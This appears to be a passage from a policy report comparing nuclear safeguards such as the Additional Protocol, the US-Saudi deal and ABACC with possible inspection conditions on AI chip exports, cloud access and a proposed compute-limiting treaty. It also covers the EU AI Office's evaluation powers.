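Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, finds these terms safer than early press reports suggested. The study must consider the risk of weapons proliferation, and the agreement prohibits the transfer of secret data about how enrichment works. Nephew argues that requiring American consent effectively gives the United States a veto over Saudi nuclear projects, but still worries about cheating and the precedent for other countries.

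The veto may have a time limit. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years if the study did not support an American-backed plant. The public text contains no such term, but the two governments exchanged two confidential letters.

In place of the protocol, the IAEA would apply a special safeguards agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. It covers only sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's analysis, and its later brief, the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), identify these main differences:

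| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for visits | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on site | The same, but only at joint sites |
| Ten-year plan for the fuel cycle | Required | Required |
| Uranium mines and mills | Inspectors may visit | No access if the work is purely Saudi |
| Research sites without nuclear material | Inspectors may visit to resolve a question | No access |
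| Undeclared sites | Inspectors may ask to visit to resolve a question | No clear right to visit; the two governments would consult the IAEA |
| Environmental sampling over wide areas | Possible once the Board approves the method | Not available |

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave a more favourable account in September. He called the Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but said Saudi Arabia was preparing to go beyond its basic obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*. He said inspectors would have powers "very, very similar" to those in a protocol for enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion (the step before enrichment), but he did not elaborate.

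Grossi and the critics may both be right, because he was describing what inspectors could do at sensitive sites and they were concerned with the rest of the country. The arrangement would help inspectors detect misuse of the joint facilities but would do little to help them find a secret one, which is what the Additional Protocol was created to help them do.

The American government's assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia declined to comment, and there is no evidence that it has broken its obligations. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could ask to visit such a place on a day's notice, but without one it would need Saudi cooperation or a special inspection.

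The agreement also changes the American position on the protocol. *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, reports that the United States was among the strongest advocates of treating the protocol as an interlocking whole, from which states could not pick the parts they liked. Under the agreement, Saudi Arabia would accept only some of those parts.

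### Was the Saudi exception necessary?

The Trump administration told Congress that earlier "inaction and indecision" had let competitors put American industry at a disadvantage, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. This is a serious argument for reactors, because Saudi Arabia had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two, and the Group's guidelines would not have stopped them from selling without a protocol. If the United States had insisted on one, Saudi Arabia might have bought its reactors elsewhere, and inspectors might have gained no extra rights.

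The argument is weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Rosatom also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The United States could have offered reactors on less strict conditions and still required the protocol for enrichment, as the 2011 rule recommends.

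The administration might argue that the new arrangement fits the rule's exception for other safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board. But its public assessment of the agreement does not discuss the Group's guidelines.

The day after the US Department of Energy announced the agreement, President Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. But the US government, which had just given up on inspection as too much to demand, was prepared to risk the sale for a different diplomatic aim.

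Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, predicts in CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times* that other exporters will make similar deals with their own friends. If Russia offered enrichment technology to a country without an Additional Protocol, American diplomats would now find it harder to object.

Congress could still block the agreement. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval in October and in early December expected a Senate vote within days. The Express Tribune considered the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, and the president could veto it if it did. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicts that the agreement will take effect later in December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and the two senators plan to keep trying to stop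 the agreement or add restrictions.

The IAEA's Board must also approve the special safeguards before any joint nuclear work begins. Grossi said in September that the IAEA would bring the text to the Board once the details were final.

The United States therefore still has some leverage. Saudi Arabia needs written American consent to enrich with American technology, so a later president could demand the protocol when the study ends. Congress could also make the protocol a condition of export licences, much as it once attached nonproliferation conditions to nuclear exports to China.

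### When does leverage hold?

A supply condition should be strongest when there are few suppliers, they agree on the condition, the buyer needs what they sell, and no supplier gives the condition up for something else. None of the four cases fully met that description:

| Buyer | Could it buy elsewhere? | Did suppliers agree on a condition? | Did the main supplier insist on the protocol? | Result |
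|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, but the Korean design needed American approval | Not for reactors | Yes | Full protocol |
| India | Hardly, before 2008 | Yes, until they exempted it | Only as a promise for later | Weak protocol, six years later |
| Egypt | Yes | Not for reactors | No | No protocol |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes for reactors; no known offer of enrichment | Only for enrichment and reprocessing | No | Extra rights at joint sites, if the Board approves |

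Agreement among suppliers seems to have mattered more than their number. Only about half a dozen countries export large reactors, which should be few enough to agree on a common rule. But Russia, the largest exporter, does not regard the protocol as an obligation, and one such supplier is enough to let a buyer like Egypt buy reactors without adopting the protocol.

India's need was the most urgent, and it got its exemption by promising to adopt an Additional Protocol. Suppliers would have done better to agree on the protocol's text and wait for it to take effect before selling India anything. Saudi Arabia was under less pressure because, as Markey pointed out, it has oil, gas, sun and wind for electricity. It could therefore wait more than ten years for the American terms to improve.

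A supplier can also keep its leverage after a sale if the buyer still depends on it. Most power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a fuel supplier could, in principle, make each delivery depend on continued inspection. Rosatom will have that option in Egypt for decades, if Russia wants to use it. Selling a country its own enrichment plant removes this leverage, because the country can then make its own fuel. The protocol is therefore most valuable as a condition before such a sale, but the United States has now agreed not to require it at that stage.

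## Could access to AI chips and cloud computing be tied to inspection?

Exporters could probably tie sales of AI chips to inspection more firmly than they tied sales of reactors to the Additional Protocol, because fewer companies make the chips and customers keep needing new ones. No government has done so. The United States restricts who may buy or rent advanced chips, but mainly to limit China's computing power. A foreign buyer can't satisfy the American rules by admitting international inspectors, because no international inspectorate for AI exists.

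### Where the supply chain is narrow

Several companies have to cooperate before anyone can train a model on a new chip. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips on the market, but it depends on TSMC to make them, on ASML's lithography machines, and on memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. Many users rent time on chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of buying their own.

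How quickly a refusal to supply does harm depends on the supplier. A cloud company can end a customer's access within hours. A country that can't buy new chips falls behind over a year or two as its rivals install better ones. A country that loses access to ASML's chipmaking machines may see little difference at first, but will then struggle for years to make competitive chips of its own. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China.

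American law reaches most of this chain through the "foreign direct product rule", which treats a chip made abroad with certain American software or equipment as an American export. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia may therefore require permission from Washington. The United States can set a condition for most of the world's AI chips without first persuading other exporters, which it had to do in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It still needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to help enforce its rules.

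### American rules since 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to setting a worldwide condition on supply. It left about 18 close allies largely free to buy and capped sales to most other countries. A capped country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security, and companies that met strict security standards could buy more.

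The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. American policy has changed several times since:

| Date | Step | Condition on buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Quotas, with more chips for countries and companies that accept security terms |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce it | No worldwide replacement |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | Tests, a volume cap, customer screening |
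| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad | A licence, wherever the subsidiary is |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | A licence for chips in data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies |
| December 2026 | Three bills cleared to join the annual defence bill | Not yet law |

BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in each shipment. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

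These terms require a good deal of evidence about what the chip is and who will use it, but none requires the buyer to prove what the chip is computing. Some terms, such as the cap and a requirement that American customers suffer no delays, have nothing to do with safety.

The May guidance dealt with Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. American officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed, so foreign buyers can hardly be expected to know what the rule required.

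### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip into China could avoid the export controls by renting the same chip in Malaysia and using it remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS found that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

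Since 19 November, the new rule has required anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

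"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. It applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a unit. Separate data centres could apparently each rent out slightly less than the threshold to the same Chinese company, as long as they were not linked.

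*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that a licence can also be required after a sale if a data centre abroad starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

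The threat of future restrictions could help an inspectorate. A data centre's owner may ignore a foreign rule about chips it has already installed, but will hesitate to do so if it needs next year's chips from the same supplier.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report the sale. BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.

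A licensing system works only as well as it is enforced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation into possible chip diversion through Singapore. The new rule depends partly on what sellers know about their customers, so a front company could get around it unless someone checks.

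### Location checks and site visits

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips.

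The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. Foster's account is plausible because roughly locating a chip by timing its replies needs no new science, though a system that resists a determined smuggler is harder to build.

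One option in the bill, "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises, would resemble nuclear inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or made at short notice, so an operator could hide chips before the auditors came. The Commerce Department could fix this by writing stricter rules, or it could choose a different mechanism and require no visits. It would have a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement it chose.

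The bill is one of three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Another would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, though negotiators could still change the text.

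In 2024, BIS created an authorisation that let vetted foreign data centres import the chips they needed without applying for a licence each time. To qualify, operators had to agree to visits by American officials. This tied access to chips to inspection, but the inspectors worked for the supplying country.

### Sales to the Gulf

The Gulf states are the largest test of what the United States asks of a friendly buyer. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have fifty times the power of a site with 100,000 H100s. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

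In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not explain these requirements in its announcement, which makes it difficult for another exporter to copy them or for another buyer to know what it would have to accept.

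The November 2026 rule also restores a general licence requirement for the Gulf states, among other countries, so American officials could ask for inspection when they consider the next large order. But the promise to invest in America gives Washington a commercial reason to approve a sale even when the buyer's security is only adequate. Washington already put selling ahead of inspection in the case of the Saudi reactors.

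### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration, drawing on a State Department release. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies, including materials and manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They call for stronger enforcement of national rules and propose five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on security and resilience.

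The San Francisco Declaration contains no inspection condition, and according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It refers to economic coercion and the unauthorised transfer of technology but does not name China. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily nevertheless objected to an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

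Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML respectively, were not among the declaration's first ten signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American official who organised the meeting, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign the following week, according to the Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members of the wider initiative, and notes the criticism that it is unfocused and not binding.

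The signatures changed little at first, and partnership did not replace licensing. On the day Singapore signed, for example, BIS released the rule that put it on the list of countries with a diversion risk.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a related American plan for a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, which would use cryptographic records to verify shipments and AI to decide which ones to check more closely. The State Department has offered up to $50 million, but by mid-November the outlet had found no public record of an award. Such a system might help track chips from factory to port, but it would not show how they are used afterwards.

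### Conditions for security and conditions for inspection

Suppose a Malaysian data centre wants 20,000 new chips. Under current rules, American officials ask who owns it, who its customers are and whether the chips might serve China. A Malaysian-owned centre with no Chinese customers could use all 20,000 to train a very powerful model without breaching the remote-access control.

An exporter that wanted to support a shared inspection norm would care much less about the customer's nationality than about whether Malaysia had agreed to let inspectors count the chips and check their use. The inspectors would report to an international body and visit data centres in Texas under the same rules.

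Every condition on chip exports now in force serves the exporting country's security. BIS or the seller collects the evidence, and the export rules don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Even the audits proposed under the Chip Security Act would look for smuggled hardware and would not check compliance with a limit on training, since no such limit exists.

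Exporters may legitimately protect their own security, and some of their records would help inspectors. For example, inspectors could use lists of remote users to compare a data centre's customers with its workload. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with a narrower purpose and took 37 years to recommend the Additional Protocol as a condition for sensitive exports. By then, however, it could refer to an agreement that the IAEA had written and was already applying.

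AI exporters have no equivalent of the Additional Protocol to cite. They would need to agree on what inspectors may see and who employs them before an inspection requirement could achieve much. India's weak protocol shows why exporters should settle these terms first. Otherwise, a buyer might satisfy a demand for "inspection" with one guided tour a year.

### A treaty that keeps chips under inspection

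In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed text for a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at MIRI and believe that AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival, so their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

The draft sets two limits on training, measured by the total number of operations:

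- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, training needs approval and monitoring.

Smaller runs would need no permission. To make these limits verifiable, members would locate their existing chips and track new ones from the factory. They could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant devices on them might later reduce the number of inspections.

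The limit of 16 chips is much stricter than the American export threshold. At about 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A data centre may rent 760 to Chinese companies without triggering the new rule, and those could reach the same total in 38 days. Export officials are trying to keep China from gaining a large advantage, while Scher and colleagues want to stop any dangerous training run, whoever carries it out.

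The draft's lower limit is harder to enforce. The same 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10²² operations in about 18 days, so a small group could carry out a run without the required approval. Detecting it would depend on informants or other intelligence. Scher and colleagues also propose restrictions on research, because better algorithms could make small runs more dangerous.

The draft treaty would offer countries that join security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and on the inputs for making them. If these measures failed, members could use economic sanctions and visa bans, or disrupt a project that seemed dangerous.

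This kind of supply condition would support a shared norm, because the largest suppliers would accept inspection themselves. The reward is also substantial, since most governments and companies want to use AI models but don't plan to train the largest ones. It would be worth less to a country that already had some chips, because it could download a published model and run it without joining.

Scher and colleagues may be too confident in expecting a coalition of the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. The two countries would start as the only members of the executive council, and other governments might resent a rule that those two could change between themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead and the risk that inspectors leak secrets.

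They include everyone because they estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The supply condition therefore has to work on the remaining countries within that time, much less than the Additional Protocol has had.

### Could buyers turn to Huawei?

An inspection condition on chip sales is weaker if the buyer has another supplier, as Egypt had when it bought Russian reactors. Huawei is the main alternative to Nvidia, but it cannot yet supply nearly as many chips. Even its best chips use more energy for the same work, although China has plenty of electricity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent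 of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese AI companies cut off from foreign chips could still use Huawei's for some of their work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is weaker evidence about training, because moving a frontier training run to a new chip is harder than moving a finished model. But it suggests that a cut-off would slow Chinese AI companies without shutting them down.

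American leverage is probably greater over countries that can't make chips. Huawei will have few chips to export as long as Chinese companies want more than it can produce, so a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that rejects American terms will have trouble filling a large data centre. This could change within a few years, and China might also decide to supply foreign customers despite a shortage at home.

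If China joined the United States in requiring inspection, Huawei's chips would come with the same condition, so buyers could not avoid inspection by switching to Huawei. The two governments could together influence almost every supplier of advanced AI chips. A condition imposed by the United States alone sends customers to Huawei whenever Huawei can supply them.

### Chips already sold

An exporter can't add a condition to a completed sale. More than a million of the chips already in use belong to owners whom Epoch AI could not name, and inspectors might have to find them without the original seller's help.

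As new chips were sold, those sold before a condition began would make up a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. If the total doubled every year, they would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. Nuclear equipment is replaced more slowly, and a reactor may run for sixty years. But the old chips would still pose a risk, because they could perform as many operations as before and better algorithms would get more from them.

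A supplier can use new sales to learn what happened to earlier ones, for instance by refusing to sell an operator more chips until inspectors have counted all the chips it already owns. This would work well with a growing cloud company but badly with a secret laboratory that already had all the chips it needed.

### Cutting off the cloud

A cloud company has much more control than a reactor supplier because it keeps the hardware and can close a customer's account the same day a dispute begins. A supplier can't repossess a working nuclear reactor, and a buyer with stored fuel can run one for a year or more after a dispute. The cloud company also has records of what the customer rented, so it would already hold some of the evidence for an inspection.

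Cutting off cloud access only affects future work. Once a customer has trained a model and copied its weights, closing the account does not take the model away. A condition on cloud access would therefore have to apply before or during a large training run. If inspectors learned of the run a month after it ended, they could punish the customer but not undo the result.

Suppliers also can't easily cut off chips they have sold outright. To do so, they would need a lock on each chip that stopped it from working unless its permission was regularly renewed. Such a lock would give an inspectorate great leverage, but every buyer would know that the supplier might use it in an unrelated dispute.

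In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian refiner, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. The sanctions interrupted an Indian company's work even though India had not imposed them. After such cases, governments may want their own data centres, even if renting is cheaper.

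### The incentive to build a separate supply

Any condition on supply gives buyers a reason to avoid it. China was already trying to make advanced chips before the United States tightened its controls in October 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its products.

Location checks can have a similar effect. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China could reasonably suspect a device that sent data only to an American company or agency. It might object less if its own engineers had helped test the design and the data went to inspectors from both countries.

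Making access conditional on inspection should create less pressure to build a separate supply than a ban does. A company that can keep its access by admitting inspectors may find that cheaper than switching to worse chips, and much cheaper than waiting for its government to build a new industry. A company barred because of where its parent is headquartered cannot regain access by admitting inspectors.

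The buyer would still have to believe that compliance would secure its supply of chips. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States changed its export terms at least five times, and Congress is about to consider another change. A country could admit inspectors, pass every check and still lose its supply over a trade dispute. To make the bargain credible, exporters would have to make commitments too, for example that a state in good standing keeps its access unless an independent panel finds a violation. Current American rules contain no such commitment, so even a willing buyer has good reason to look for a second supplier.

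## Can a regional or bilateral inspectorate replace a universal one?

Brazil and Argentina have never accepted the Additional Protocol, but they have inspected each other's nuclear plants for more than thirty years. Under its 2011 rule, the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts these inspections, for now, as sufficient for the two countries to buy enrichment and reprocessing technology.

AI inspection could also begin regionally or bilaterally. A universal inspectorate is a long way off, but the EU can already demand access to AI models, and the United States and China could in principle inspect each other without waiting for other countries.

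### How Brazil and Argentina check each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were rivals outside the NPT, and both had enriched uranium in plants that the IAEA did not inspect. They announced a common nuclear policy in November 1990, and Nuclear Engineering International dates their reciprocal inspections from that declaration. On 18 July 1991 they signed a treaty that created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. *Regional Arrangements Nuclear Weapon Free Zones and ABACC* (2004) notes that both congresses ratified the treaty, which made its shared accounting system binding law in each country. The treaty took effect on 12 December.

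The next day the two governments and ABACC signed a four-party comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all nuclear material in both countries. Dias (2024) explains that the two governments wanted to show the world that their programmes were peaceful. The agreement took effect in March 1994, before Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The regional arrangement therefore brought both countries under full IAEA inspection before the NPT required it.

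ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most work for nuclear bodies in their own country and join ABACC for particular missions. They audit accounts and measure material much as IAEA inspectors do, and the two agencies often inspect together. The IAEA takes ABACC's work into account but draws its own conclusions. If the IAEA found a violation, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

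ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025 and carried out 119 inspections. It covers 75 facilities, which works out to an average of about three inspections per facility every two years.

### What the arrangement leaves out

The four-party agreement gives the IAEA roughly the rights it had in Iraq before 1991. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich note in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that inspectors have no right to enter undeclared places in Brazil or Argentina except through a special inspection, the procedure that North Korea defied in 1993. The IAEA can therefore conclude only that declared material in the two countries stayed in peaceful use.

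ABACC's own inspectors also work from declarations. An Argentine engineer who has visited Brazilian plants for years may notice things an outsider would miss, but has no right to look in an undeclared building. Jonas and colleagues write that the arrangement deals with undeclared activities only indirectly, through the confidence the two countries have built.

The Additional Protocol would reveal more. *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2010) reports that the protocol would oblige Brazil to disclose any stocks of high-level radioactive waste, which would be evidence of past undeclared processing.

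Both countries publicly maintain that ABACC makes the protocol unnecessary, but Argentine officials were less sure in private. According to Hibbs, Brazil's refusal made them uneasy because ABACC, unlike the protocol, does not provide for short-notice inspections. They did not expect a democratic Brazil to seek nuclear weapons, but they thought the protocol would give greater assurance. These are second-hand accounts from 2012 or earlier. Still, ABACC is supposed to reassure Argentina about Brazil, and if Argentine officials wanted more access, countries with no inspectors in Brazil have even less reason to be satisfied.

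Nothing in ABACC's rules prevents Brazil and Argentina from giving it the protocol's powers, but that would not be enough for the rest of the world. Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers* (2011) that a regional arrangement would have to give the IAEA itself the same access and tools as the protocol.

### How exporters came to accept ABACC

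The Nuclear Suppliers Group began negotiating stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing exports in 2004. Early proposals required buyers to have an Additional Protocol. Brazil and Argentina were the only members that had refused to sign one, and either could block the rule.

A draft from November 2008 would have let a buyer without a protocol qualify through a "regional arrangement approved by the IAEA" that served "the same objective". Hibbs calls this shorthand for ABACC, and objected that it treated an institution as equivalent to a set of inspection rights. South Africa, which has a protocol, still opposed making one a condition, and Turkey blocked the draft in June 2010 because of other restrictions. Pretorius (2013) cites a report that one draft would have accepted only regional agreements concluded before a particular year, which would have stopped other countries from copying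 ABACC to avoid the protocol.

Goldschmidt urged the Nuclear Suppliers Group to delete any wording that equated a regional system such as ABACC with the Additional Protocol. The text that members approved in Noordwijk in June 2011 dropped the phrase "the same objective". It lets a buyer rely on such a system "pending this", meaning until the buyer has an Additional Protocol.

Jonas and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Group's consultative body, read "pending this" as a hope that Brazil and Argentina would eventually adopt the protocol or at least its main measures. They argue that suppliers were comfortable with the exception because both countries already had enrichment and reprocessing technology and ABACC had a clean record. On this reading, the Group judged two familiar countries and did not declare ABACC as good as the protocol.

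But the Group set no deadline. Fifteen years later neither country has a protocol, and the exception has removed one reason to adopt it.

### Euratom's members have both

Most EU countries accept both regional inspection and the Additional Protocol. European Commission officials carry out inspections for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dates from 1957. They inspect civil nuclear material even in France, which has nuclear weapons.

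An ABACC official recalled, in a talk published in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, that ABACC's founders first wanted an organisation much like Euratom but ended up with something quite different. European plant operators report directly to the European Commission, while Brazilian and Argentine operators report to a national authority, which reports to ABACC. The Commission can also punish companies that break the rules, and in serious cases can put them under outside management for up to four months.

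The EU's members accepted the protocol in addition to regional inspection, although they could have argued, as Brazil and Argentina do, that their neighbours already inspected them. Euratom checks the accounts, the IAEA verifies them independently, and the protocol lets the IAEA look for undeclared work. Euratom also makes the protocol easier to apply, because some governments leave part of the reporting to the Commission.

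### Four tests for a substitute

These two cases suggest four questions about any arrangement that its members offer in place of universal inspection:

1. Are the inspectors independent of the state they inspect? ABACC does fairly well, because each country's inspectors come from a former rival. They could go easy on each other in the hope of similar treatment, but the IAEA's presence makes this riskier.
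2. Can they reach places that the state has not declared? ABACC cannot, and Euratom's members rely on the protocol for this.
3. Would a country outside the arrangement believe the findings? Chile has no inspectors in ABACC, so it has to rely mainly on the IAEA's conclusions about Brazil and Argentina.
4. Does the arrangement bring its members closer to the universal rule, or does it relieve the pressure to join? ABACC has done both. It helped bring two countries into the IAEA's basic system, then gave them an argument for going no further.

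An arrangement can fail some of these tests and still be worth having. Brazil and Argentina are much easier to trust with ABACC than they would be with no inspectors. But an arrangement should count as a substitute for the universal rule only if it passes the first three tests.

### Who inspects in other treaties

ABACC is unusual because two countries created a permanent agency to inspect them. Pairs of states usually send their own inspectors, as researchers found when they analysed a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in 2026. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015:

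| | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms that use inspectors from an institution | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Usual arrangement | The parties inspect each other (95%) | Divided almost evenly between institutions and other arrangements |

They also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors that states send to each other. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals in declared plants. The body set up to monitor the nuclear test ban has a worldwide network of 337 facilities.

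Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of compute as the main method and site visits as a backstop. Their argument is sensible, since a hundred countries could hardly inspect one another in pairs. But their figures cover which mechanisms negotiators chose and don't measure how well those mechanisms worked. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The numbers are also small, and the bilateral treaties they name are all between the United States and the Soviet Union.

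### The EU's powers over AI models

The European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, is the closest thing to a working regional inspectorate for AI. Under current law, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when evaluating a model, to demand its weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission can make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn which tests they ran. In urgent cases it can order a company to keep a model off the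 market before formal proceedings begin.

The AI Office is independent of the companies it examines, and most of the largest are not European. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners or staff with a developer or have had a contract with one in the past year. The office's main weakness is its small size. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. An outside study cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

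Recruiting inspectors will be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An official who hopes to join one of those companies may also hesitate to embarrass it.

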